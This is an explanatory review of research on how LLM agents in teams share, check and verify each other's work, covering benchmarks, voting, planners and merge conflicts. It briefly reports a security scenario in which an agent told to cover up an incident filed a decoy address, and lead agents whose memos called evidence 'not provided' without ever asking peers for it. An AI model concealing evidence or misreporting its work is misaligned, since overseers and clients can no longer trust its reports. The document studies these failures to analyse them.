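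Agents checked reliably when the task required it. In one scenario, an agent had to compare a trained model's outputs with a reference before approving it for release. The first version failed by a wide margin, the agent that had trained the model resubmitted it, and the third and fourth rounds found no difference. The researchers conclude that unless the protocol performs the check, a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member.

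### Documents that nobody asked for

In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to write a document while its peers held some of the sources. Some leads contacted nobody, although the directory listed every peer. One lead with four peers decided that they had "no role in this deliverable". Leads using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sent no messages in 46 runs and didn't mention the other agents in any of them. The wording of the task mattered most. When the instructions named the documents that peers held, leads usually asked for them. Otherwise, they tended to work with what they had.

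Other leads asked their teammates for information but filed before all the replies arrived. One lead had to compare several estimates of a company's market share. It filed its memo after hearing from the financial analyst, while the specialist who held the main expert report was still preparing a reply. When the specialist tried to send its assessment, the channel had closed. The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1. Early filing was more common in larger teams, where a lead has more replies to wait for.

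In another run of the same task, the lead contacted none of its three peers. Its memo listed the expert report among the material it had not reviewed "because not provided", and also listed the sales data as missing. One peer had the report, and another had the sales data.

A client couldn't tell from that memo what had happened. The lead would have written the same words if the report didn't exist, if a peer had refused to share it, if the lead had never asked for it, or if the lead had read it and wanted to hide its contents. Only logs can distinguish these cases. The directory and the peers' containers show whether anyone had the report, the message log shows whether the lead asked for it, and the lead's own container shows whether it opened the file.

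The researchers had reason to take the last possibility seriously, because in some of their security scenarios an agent had private instructions to cover up the cause of an incident. The logs show that one such agent received both a decoy address and proof of which machine the attacker had used, and filed the decoy. Logs are less conclusive about a lead agent that never asked its peers, because they would look the same whether it overlooked its peers or avoided them on purpose.

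### Colleagues who answer the wrong question

Some of the same models do go back to a peer when its answer is plainly inadequate. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 tasks in which a main agent has to collect evidence split among several colleagues. In one task, it must decide whether any of three candidates qualifies for a senior mining job and, if so, add up the payments the candidate would receive.

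Every task comes in four versions. In the reliable version, all the colleagues answer correctly. In each of the others, one colleague's first response has a flaw:

- It gives the wrong context. The job requires a background check from March, which the best candidate passed, but the colleague reports that he failed the one in April.
- It is too vague. The job requires 12 years of experience, and the colleague says that the candidate has between 5 and 30.
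- It never comes, as if the colleague had overlooked the request.

The main agent can always recover by asking again. The table shows how often five of the models reached the right decision and the right figure.

| Main agent | Reliable | Wrong context | Too vague | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
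| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 51.9% |

For 12 of the 13 models, a missing reply lowered accuracy by no more than 3.3 percentage points. An answer about the wrong context lowered it by 6.0 to 78.8 points. A missing reply did far less harm than a plausible reply about the wrong context, but only because the main agent had asked a question and could see that the answer was missing. B, by contrast, never asked A about field names, so it has no sign that an answer is missing.

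GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did about equally well with reliable colleagues, but when a colleague's reply was about the wrong context, GPT-5.6 Sol followed up in 46.6% of tasks and Opus 5 in 90.8%. When several colleagues failed in different ways in the same task, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six models compared, was right 45.2% of the time.

A general warning hardly helped. When Huang and colleagues told four of the smaller models at the start that some of the other agents might be unreliable, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points in any of the four versions. Telling the main agent which reply had given the wrong context and what to ask for instead worked better, bringing four of six models close to their normal accuracy. The other two stayed far below theirs, so they had trouble using the corrected evidence as well as noticing the problem.

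These follow-ups go back to the same colleague, so they are not verification in the strict sense. The colleague always tells the truth when the main agent asks the right question, and in the mining example its flawed reply even names the month it covers, which is the wrong one. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents notice that a reply doesn't fit the question. An agent could do this perfectly and still believe a colleague who gave a false result for the right month. That probably explains why the Salesforce-led researchers, who also used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found that no agent went back to test a claim.

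### Training agents to share and use evidence

If models don't follow up enough, developers could try to train them to. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a simple game for this in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. A table rates four options on five attributes, each as −1, 0 or +1, and the team must find the option with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so it has to share what it knows and ask its teammates for the rest.

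A program rewards each message by how much it helps the others. It first calculates Pᵢ, the probability that agent i should give to the correct option, based on the ratings that the agent has. The team's surprisal is then

Φ = −Σ log₂ Pᵢ

and a message is worth the amount by which it lowers Φ. If a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, the surprisal falls by one bit for each, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating what everyone knows is worth nothing. The program values a question by what a truthful answer would be worth, and it penalises invented ratings.

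The word "verifiable" in the title describes these rewards. The program can compare every statement with the full table, but the agents can't. When scoring how well an agent used its information, the program treats a teammate's report as true unless the agent saw the rating itself. An agent that relies on a false report can therefore earn as much reward as one that relies on a true report. The training teaches agents to use what they hear, which is useful when teammates are honest, but gives them no reason to doubt it.

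Chen and colleagues trained three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven other tasks that require teamwork. All three models improved on every task. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about 4.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points when the researchers rewarded only the team's final result.

Training had a modest effect on verification. In conversations from three of the tasks, the share with missing or incomplete checks fell from 51.3% to 45.9%, and the share in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. Faulty checks (20.1% before training, 20.8% after) and withholding (18.5% and 18.7%) did not become rarer. The result for withholding is surprising, since the training directly rewarded disclosure and agents revealed more of their private facts in one of the tasks. Perhaps they shared more overall but still left out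 the facts that would have settled the question.

### When a check is worth its cost

More checking isn't always better. A check is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the claim is wrong, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of the check. B can estimate p from A's record, including what A's past silences turned out to mean. The rule also assumes that the check would reveal the error and that the agent would then act on it. The shopping agent found the contradiction in the merchant's story and still went without tents, so its check gained it nothing.

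In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) built a game in which all three quantities matter. Four agents are locked in a room, and each knows the answer to one of four puzzles. To escape, one of them has to volunteer a password made up of all four answers. An agent can see who has endorsed each answer, but not the answer itself. Each agent starts with four coins. In every round it can pass, pay a coin to solve another agent's puzzle for itself, or volunteer a password, drawing on answers it hasn't seen. A correct password frees everyone still alive, with their remaining coins. A wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random.

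Suppose an agent has four coins, no one else is about to volunteer, and the agent trusts every answer except D's, which it thinks is wrong with probability p. If it volunteers now, it can expect 4(1 − p) coins. If it pays for a check and then volunteers, it keeps three. Checking is therefore the better choice only if p is above 25%.

But the check takes a round. If four agents are alive and nobody volunteers, this agent has a one-in-four chance of dying before it can use what it has learned. That lowers the expected value of checking from 3 coins to 2.25, so the agent should now check only if p is above about 44%. A delay can matter as much as the price of the check, including for B if others are waiting for its report.

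In the experiment, a script controlled D, and three of the agents ran on the model under test. Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with agents that did not. The table shows how often the agents checked when D was always right, and how many survived when D sometimes failed.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, with memory | Survival when D sometimes failed |
|---|---|---|---|
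| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 43.8% |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% once the team had proved reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking and rarely volunteered, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. Chen argues from these results that requiring agents to check as much as possible would not make them safer.

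That is sound where delay is dangerous, as it is by design in this game. But the experiment doesn't show that checking caused the hesitation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a weaker model and may have done badly for other reasons. The experiment is also weaker evidence about trust in one particular partner than Chen suggests. Without memory, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's concerned D's puzzle, so most of the reduction for these two models must have been in checks on the other agents, which ran on the same model.

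The models responded differently to D's errors. After D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 47.5% of its checks at D, while Opus kept spreading its checks across the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong. The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but only 24% when the two failures were four games apart. An agent that simply counted errors would have estimated the same p in both cases. These comparisons between models are rough because each condition had only five to ten runs.

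### Watching a few teammates

Checking also takes more work as the team grows. If each of 20 agents watches the other 19, the team has 380 monitoring links. Researchers studying robot and simulated teams looked for ways to use fewer.

*Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2001) gives an example with three simulated helicopters. Two attackers wait on the ground while a scout flies ahead. When the scout finds the enemy, it radios the attackers, and the plan changes so that the scout lands and the attackers fly to join it. One attacker's radio fails, so it keeps waiting, but it can see that the scout has landed and the other attacker is in the air. It can't tell whether the scout is following the new plan or an order to halt, or whether the other attacker is joining the scout or flying somewhere else. But neither teammate is doing what the old plan requires, so the waiting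 attacker knows that something has changed.

An agent whose behaviour always shows which of two plans it is following is a key agent for those plans. In the example, the scout is a key agent for the old and new plans, because it flies under one and lands under the other. Kaminka (2008), in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, proved that a team can detect every disagreement about its plan, without false alarms, if it meets three conditions:

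1. For every pair of plans, the team has at least one key agent.
2. Each agent that isn't a key agent for a pair including its own plan watches one that is.
3. All the key agents for the same pair of plans watch each other.

In a team of 20 with two plans and three key agents, the 17 others each watch one key agent, and the three key agents watch each other. That makes 17 + 6 = 23 pairs, compared with 380 if every agent watched every other. The proof assumes that each observer always counts the real plan among the possibilities, that all observers interpret the same behaviour the same way, and that when in doubt they choose the interpretation with the least disagreement.

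A single supervisor can save effort too. Kaminka shows that it needs to watch only the key agents to find every disagreement it would have found by watching everyone. Either way, it may miss some disagreements, because it assumes that teammates agree when their behavior is ambiguous.

Even the lower number can be hard to achieve. Kaminka reconstructed thousands of situations from simulated robot football, where a player can usually see only two or three key agents, and found that the conditions held in about 5% of a game. He conjectured, but didn't prove, that it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other. That weaker requirement would cover over 70% of the situations.

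Coding agents that work in separate containers can't see each other's behaviour. Kaminka notes that any agent can become a key agent by broadcasting what it is doing. This works if the agent is honest and the only problem is a broken radio or a blocked view. But a broadcast is an announcement, so the observer again relies on the agent's word. A log that the agent's tools write automatically would avoid this.

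The method also detects only differences between teammates' plans. A and B agree that A should change the billing file for the new tax, so monitoring their plans would not reveal a problem when A renamed the field. It would not detect a mistaken plan that the whole team followed, either.

### Whether a vote can replace a check

Instead of reading the billing file, B could ask several peers whether `customer_id` has changed and go with the majority. This protects B if one of them is mistaken or lying, provided enough honest agents outvote it.

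Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out how many are needed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). If up to f agents are Byzantine, and agents can't prove to each other what a third agent told them, a team of N agents can be sure of agreeing only if

N ≥ 3f + 1

Three agents exchanging unsigned messages can't reliably agree if one of them may lie. Suppose A tells B that it has renamed the field, and a reviewer, R, tells B that A told R the opposite. B can't tell whether A gave conflicting accounts or R is misreporting A, because B receives the same two messages either way. The same argument applies to a larger team if a third of its agents may be Byzantine, because each third can be treated as one of the three agents. If A signed its messages, R could show B exactly what A had sent, and the team could reach agreement with fewer honest members.

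Adding a fourth agent, S, solves the problem. A sends a message to each of the other three, who then tell each other what they heard. If R is the liar, A's own message and S's accurate account outnumber R's false one, so B reaches the right answer. If A is the liar and sends them different messages, B, R and S all compare the same three messages and settle on the same answer.

That answer need not be true. The protocol guarantees that honest agents agree and that they accept what an honest sender told them. If A has renamed the field but tells all three that it hasn't, they will agree that it hasn't, and B's report will still break. More voters wouldn't help, because they would know only what A said about the field.

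An agent often can't check a peer's answer by asking another peer. In Huang et al.'s tasks, each peer holds a different piece of evidence, so no second opinion is available. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy fell from 11.6% to 0.2% when the number of peers who answered about the wrong context rose from one to three.

Language models can also give up correct answers to side with a wrong majority, according to research cited by Chen, Lin and colleagues. One of the seven tasks in their own study tests how models answer under this pressure. Their training improved scores on it only slightly, from 49.8% to 53.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

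For a vote to be more accurate than its members, their errors have to be at least partly independent. Suppose three agents each report the field's name correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. If all three read the same copy of the file, and the copy is out of date 20% of the time, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Their unanimity would look reassuring in both cases.

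Agents can easily mistake a shared limitation for confirmation. In one scenario in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, agents had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and some teams had no member with web access. In one such team, two agents each tried to get online and failed. One of them described this as "two independent agents, two independent checks, same conclusion". The conclusion was right that time, because neither agent had access.

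In another team, one agent had internet access but came to believe it had none. Its built-in tool for fetching web pages refused two requests, and it never tried the command line, which would have worked. It told the agent filing the answer that it couldn't get online, and the team failed the task. Elsewhere, an agent with the same access used the command line and found that Spain had won 1–0. If a second agent had relied on the same built-in tool, it would have failed too and seemed to confirm the first agent's mistake.

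Using the same model can have a similar effect, because agents that reason alike may misread a file in the same way, just as the dining philosophers all reached for the fork on the same side. A useful second check therefore needs a different source or method. B learns more from one agent that has read the billing file after A's change than from ten that have only heard from A. A test of the combined code would catch the broken report even if all those agents were wrong.

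## Whether state is enough without knowledge of plans

A test of the combined code can run only after A and B have both written their changes, and by then one of them may have to redo its work. B has to learn of the rename earlier to avoid that. Seeing A's files while A is still editing them might be enough, and then neither agent would have to announce anything. Or B might need to know what A plans to do next.

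Engineers who design connected cars distinguish current state from plans. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) follows an industry standard in using "status" for a car's reports of what it observes now and "intent" for its reports of what it will do. When a car wants to join a motorway, a car approaching in the nearest lane may hold its speed or move over to make room, and its current position is consistent with either. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) compares cars that broadcast their intentions with cars that predict each other's paths from position and speed. Cars can make such predictions because a car can't change course instantly, but code offers no comparable clue to an agent's next edit.

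*CodeCRDT*, whose agents coordinate by observing a shared document, sets three conditions for this approach. Agents must be able to get notice of each change, they must all end up seeing the same version, and nothing may undo completed work. Coding agents usually work on separate copies, so they fail the first condition until they merge. A's rename also strains the third, because it breaks B's finished report even though it doesn't undo any of B's work.

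### Watching files instead of waiting for announcements

Tools for human programmers have long used both approaches. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites Palantír, which shows programmers their conflicts before they combine their work, and Cassandra, which schedules tasks so that fewer conflicts arise. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) compared conflict warnings with task scheduling for language-model agents. Muku built both into Nerveplane, which runs on the programmer's own machine, and wrote a set of tests, NP-Bench, to evaluate them.

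Nerveplane detects agents' work directly instead of relying on them to announce it. A background program polls each agent's working copy and records an event when the set of changed files differs from the previous poll. It then determines which agents to notify, such as those in the same repository or those in another repository whose code uses a changed interface. According to Nerveplane's *Concepts* documentation, language-model agents don't reliably follow reporting rules, so a log that depended on their reports would be missing entries.

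Polling would reveal that A had edited a file it never mentioned. It also gives earlier notice than a merge, because the program reads A's copy while A is still working. But a list of changed files doesn't show that A renamed a field. If A adds the tax at two o'clock and renames the field at three, the billing file is on the list both times, so the second edit might not trigger a new event if polling works as Muku describes it.

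### A plan made before anyone edits

Nerveplane's planner works from declarations. Each task w comes with a scope σ(w), the files it will write, and a set c(w) of the things it uses but doesn't write. Two tasks overlap if

σ(w₁) ∩ σ(w₂) ≠ ∅

and the second depends on the first if

σ(w₁) ∩ c(w₂) ≠ ∅

To see how the planner uses these, suppose a third agent, C, has to add late fees to the billing file. The planner receives the tasks in the order A, B, C and takes these steps:

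1. It looks for dependencies. B's report uses the billing file, which both A and C will write, so B depends on both.
2. It looks for overlaps. A is the first on the list to write the billing file, so A owns it. The planner marks C for reassignment because C would write there too, and marks B because B has to adapt to what the others change.
3. It orders the merges so that each producer comes before its consumers, which gives A, C, B. If the dependencies form a circle, it drops one of them.
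4. It assigns the tasks to batches that can run at the same time. Taking them in merge order, it puts each in the first batch where no other task writes the same files. A goes into batch 1 and C into batch 2. B writes a different file from A, so it joins A in batch 1.

Each agent gets its assignment before it starts. If the declarations are accurate and the agents keep to their assignments, no two agents edit the same file at once.

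B may therefore write its report before A's change exists. Merging A first doesn't help unless B has already been told what the change will be, so in Muku's live tests the dependent agent also received the exact change and an instruction to write code for it. In effect, the planner passed on a declared intention. In the running example, A declares only the tax change, so the planner could identify B's dependence on the billing file but would have no new field name to give B.

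### Why the warning did not help

NP-Bench compares agents that work without coordination, agents that get a warning when Nerveplane detects a relevant change, and agents that get an assignment from the planner. It merges their work with Git and counts a success if the merge has no conflict and the result passes a check.

The main live test closely resembles the case of the renamed field. One agent changes an invoice's `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents. Another agent, working on its own copy, writes code that totals invoices. The two changes merge without conflict, but the total is broken unless the second agent has adapted its code to the new field.

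| Test | No coordination | Warning | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios that succeeded | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Merge conflicts in the simulation | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Live runs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Live runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Live runs, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Without coordination, only one of the nine simulated scenarios succeeded, a control with unrelated tasks. With the warning, three of the other eight also succeeded. The warning worked as well as the planner when one agent started after the other had finished, but failed when they worked at the same time, because it came after the second agent had made its edit. When eight agents rewrote one file, the warning left 28 lines of wasted work, the same as with no coordination.

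These results follow largely from how Muku built the simulation. The agents followed a script and made the right edit whenever they got a warning in time or an assignment from the planner. The simulation therefore tests whether messages arrive in time, but not whether a real agent would respond to them correctly.

In the live runs, the agents also received a deliberately vague warning, only that a teammate might be editing a certain file. Muku argues that this is realistic for a system that has just sensed a change. The agents' replies show that they knew something might change and used the old field anyway. This suggests that the warning reached them before they had finished, and that its vagueness was a large part of why they used the old field. The second agent's copy didn't contain the new field, so the agent had nowhere to look it up.

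Other evidence also suggests that a message's content matters, not only its timing. When Xia and colleagues gave agents a precise description of a finished change before the agents wrote their own code, most runs recovered. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) comes closer to testing a detailed but late warning. Two agents each wrote half the methods of a program component from method names and inputs alone. One was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, so their halves often clashed. A third agent then tried to merge the halves, in some cases with an automatic report of the clashes.

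The report made no difference when the merging agent had no other guidance. With the full specification, the merged code passed 88.9% of tests, about the same as code from a single agent, and adding the report lowered this by 6.6 percentage points. A report that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary doesn't show which is right. However, the specification also described what each method should do, so the merging agent could have used it to rewrite faulty code as well as to resolve the conflict.

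In Chacón Sartori's study, the two agents couldn't see the code that set up their shared data. They did worse than a single agent, and Chacón Sartori attributes 11 percentage points of the gap to hidden information and 16 to the difficulty of coordinating. On that estimate, showing them that code would have closed less than half of the gap.

Muku's test has several limits. Fifteen successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 80%, and Haiku's three successes in five runs are compatible with a rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. Muku wrote the declarations by hand and assumed they were accurate, and Nerveplane can't yet work them out from a task description. Nerveplane also only advises agents on where to write, whereas Claim Plane blocks undeclared changes. When Muku tested whether agents follow this advice, all five kept to their assignments, but the test was a simple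 case with one shared file.

Muku also designed the system, the scenarios and the warning. The planner's agents got earlier and more detailed information than the warned agents, and they also got assigned scopes and a merge order, so the test can't show which of these differences mattered. No arrangement let the second agent read the first agent's changed files, so the warning's failure isn't evidence against checking shared state.

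### Plans, messages and finished code

Mediratta and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because in one of their arrangements an agent gets its partner's finished code and nothing else. They used 155 pairs of programming requests, with one request in each pair taken from an existing benchmark and the other written by either the researchers or a language model. In contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone designs for both. In complementary pairs, the two changes have to share an interface. A pair of agents succeeded if any of three merge methods produced code that met both requests.

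The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.8, which attempted 85 of the pairs, and the average for six combinations of other models and agent software, which attempted all of them.

| Arrangement | Contradictory, Opus | Complementary, Opus | Contradictory, others | Complementary, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Second agent starts from the first's finished code | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
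| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| In parallel, free messaging | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| In parallel, synchronised messages | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| In parallel, messages and partner's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Knowing that a peer existed made no significant difference for Opus. Synchronised messaging required agents to exchange plans before starting, report each significant change and confirm their assumptions before finishing. In some cases this helped slightly more than free messaging, but it cost more. Opus agents did better with separate inboxes than with a shared message file, reaching 32% and 77%. However, on contradictory pairs, agents with separate inboxes used 2.23 times as many tokens as a single agent, weighted by price.

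For Opus, working from finished code did about as well as the best parallel arrangement, and for the other models it did better on contradictory pairs. It also used fewer tokens. On contradictory pairs, Opus used 1.18 times the single agent's tokens when working from finished code, compared with 2.74 times when each agent knew its partner's request. This is good evidence for the checking view, since finished code also contains decisions that its author would have forgotten to mention.

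In one pair of contradictory requests, one was to replace the rules for valid variable names in Ansible, a program for managing computers, and the other was to add an option to accept names with dots. Opus met both requests whenever the agents took turns, in either order, but failed whenever they worked in parallel, even when each agent had its partner's request.

Taking turns makes the second agent wait, and with 100 agents, the last would wait for 99 others. Finished code also doesn't show why someone wrote it. In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs, the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had added. Both requests succeeded in 26% of runs with this kind of overwriting, compared with 55% of runs without it.

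Overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when agents were given the edit history, which Mediratta and colleagues had expected to reduce it. Judging by the transcripts, agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the second agent was told that another had already worked in the repository and that it should continue from there, but not that the first agent had a different request. A sentence stating the first agent's purpose might have prevented much of the overwriting, though nobody tested this.

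Agents that worked in parallel reached a concrete agreement in 59% of their conversations about contradictory pairs, but 61% of those runs still ended in a merge conflict. Some pairs of agents agreed on a design but not on who would write the code, and then both edited the same function.

When agents knew each other's requests, they named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of their conversations about contradictory pairs. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. In 15% of runs, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew. Ownership is a plan about future edits, so agents can't read it from the code before those edits are made.

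However, the partner's request may not account for the whole improvement. Unlike the ordinary messaging instructions, the instructions in that arrangement stated that the agents' changes would be merged and that both requests had to be met afterwards, and they included a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a reply.

### Rules that the code does not state

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) describes edits that Git can't combine, merged code that doesn't compile, and semantic conflicts, in which the code merges and compiles but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions.

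Xia and colleagues give an example of a semantic conflict in a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds up lookups by keeping a copy of each price after the first one. It also edits the existing update function so that changing a price deletes the old copy. Another agent adds a function that changes many prices at once, writing straight to the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But if a customer looks up an item that costs 100, and the shop then uses the new function to reduce it to 80, the next customer still sees 100, because the new function doesn't delete the copy.

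A renamed field usually causes an error that someone notices, whereas this service keeps running and shows the wrong price. Reading the other agent's finished code might not prevent this mistake either. The code shows that one function deletes the old copy, but not that every function that changes a price must do so. A version check could make the second agent reread the code, but the agent would still have to infer the rule. The first agent could have written the rule in a comment, or added a test that fails if any update leaves an old price behind.

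Some decisions leave no trace in the code. In another of Muku's tests, a repository contained two sign-in modules that offered the same function. The team had approved only one, but nothing in the repository indicated which. Without a record of the decision, agents chose the wrong module in all five runs with each of two Claude models. When an earlier session had saved the decision in a shared memory, they chose the right one every time.

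The agents without the record described the choice as a tie. Random guessing would produce ten wrong choices in a row about once in 1,000 times, so the models probably shared a preference for the module the team had rejected. The error rate might have been much lower if Muku had made that module the approved one. Even then, the agents would have been right only by luck, because they could not have learned the team's decision from the code.

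Muku also tested whether agents overlook facts available to them. Both Claude models found the current version of a payment format among four similar ones in up to 100,000 tokens of code. If this holds more widely, agents miss a peer's change more often because they lack access to it than because they overlook it.

### State that another organisation holds

Nerveplane can poll working copies because they are all on one machine. If A worked for a supplier and B for a shop, B normally couldn't read A's files. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this problem cross-organisational opacity. Neither organisation can inspect how the other's agent is set up or what it is doing, and each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary. Agents in the Salesforce-led experiments couldn't open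 each other's files either.

The organisations can share some records but may read them differently. The supplier's agent might take a field called "deadline" to mean the day goods leave the warehouse, while the shop's agent takes it to mean the day they arrive. If both agents store 9 October, their records match and neither has said anything false. The shop discovers the problem when the goods don't arrive on that day.

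Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations agree in advance on what such terms mean, test their agents together, and settle how they will resolve disputes. A shared platform can also enforce a common message format, which ensures that a deadline field is present but not that both sides interpret it the same way. An agent should get a person's approval before making a commitment that is valuable or hard to reverse. This matters more between organisations because neither can undo a completed transaction alone. Reid and colleagues propose these steps as part of a framework for managing risk and don't measure how well they work.

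The shop's agent can still check some claims against records the supplier doesn't control. A carrier's tracking log can show whether the goods have left, and a bank's record can show whether a refund has arrived. But neither record will show that the supplier's agent plans to cancel next week's delivery, so the shop depends on that agent to announce it.
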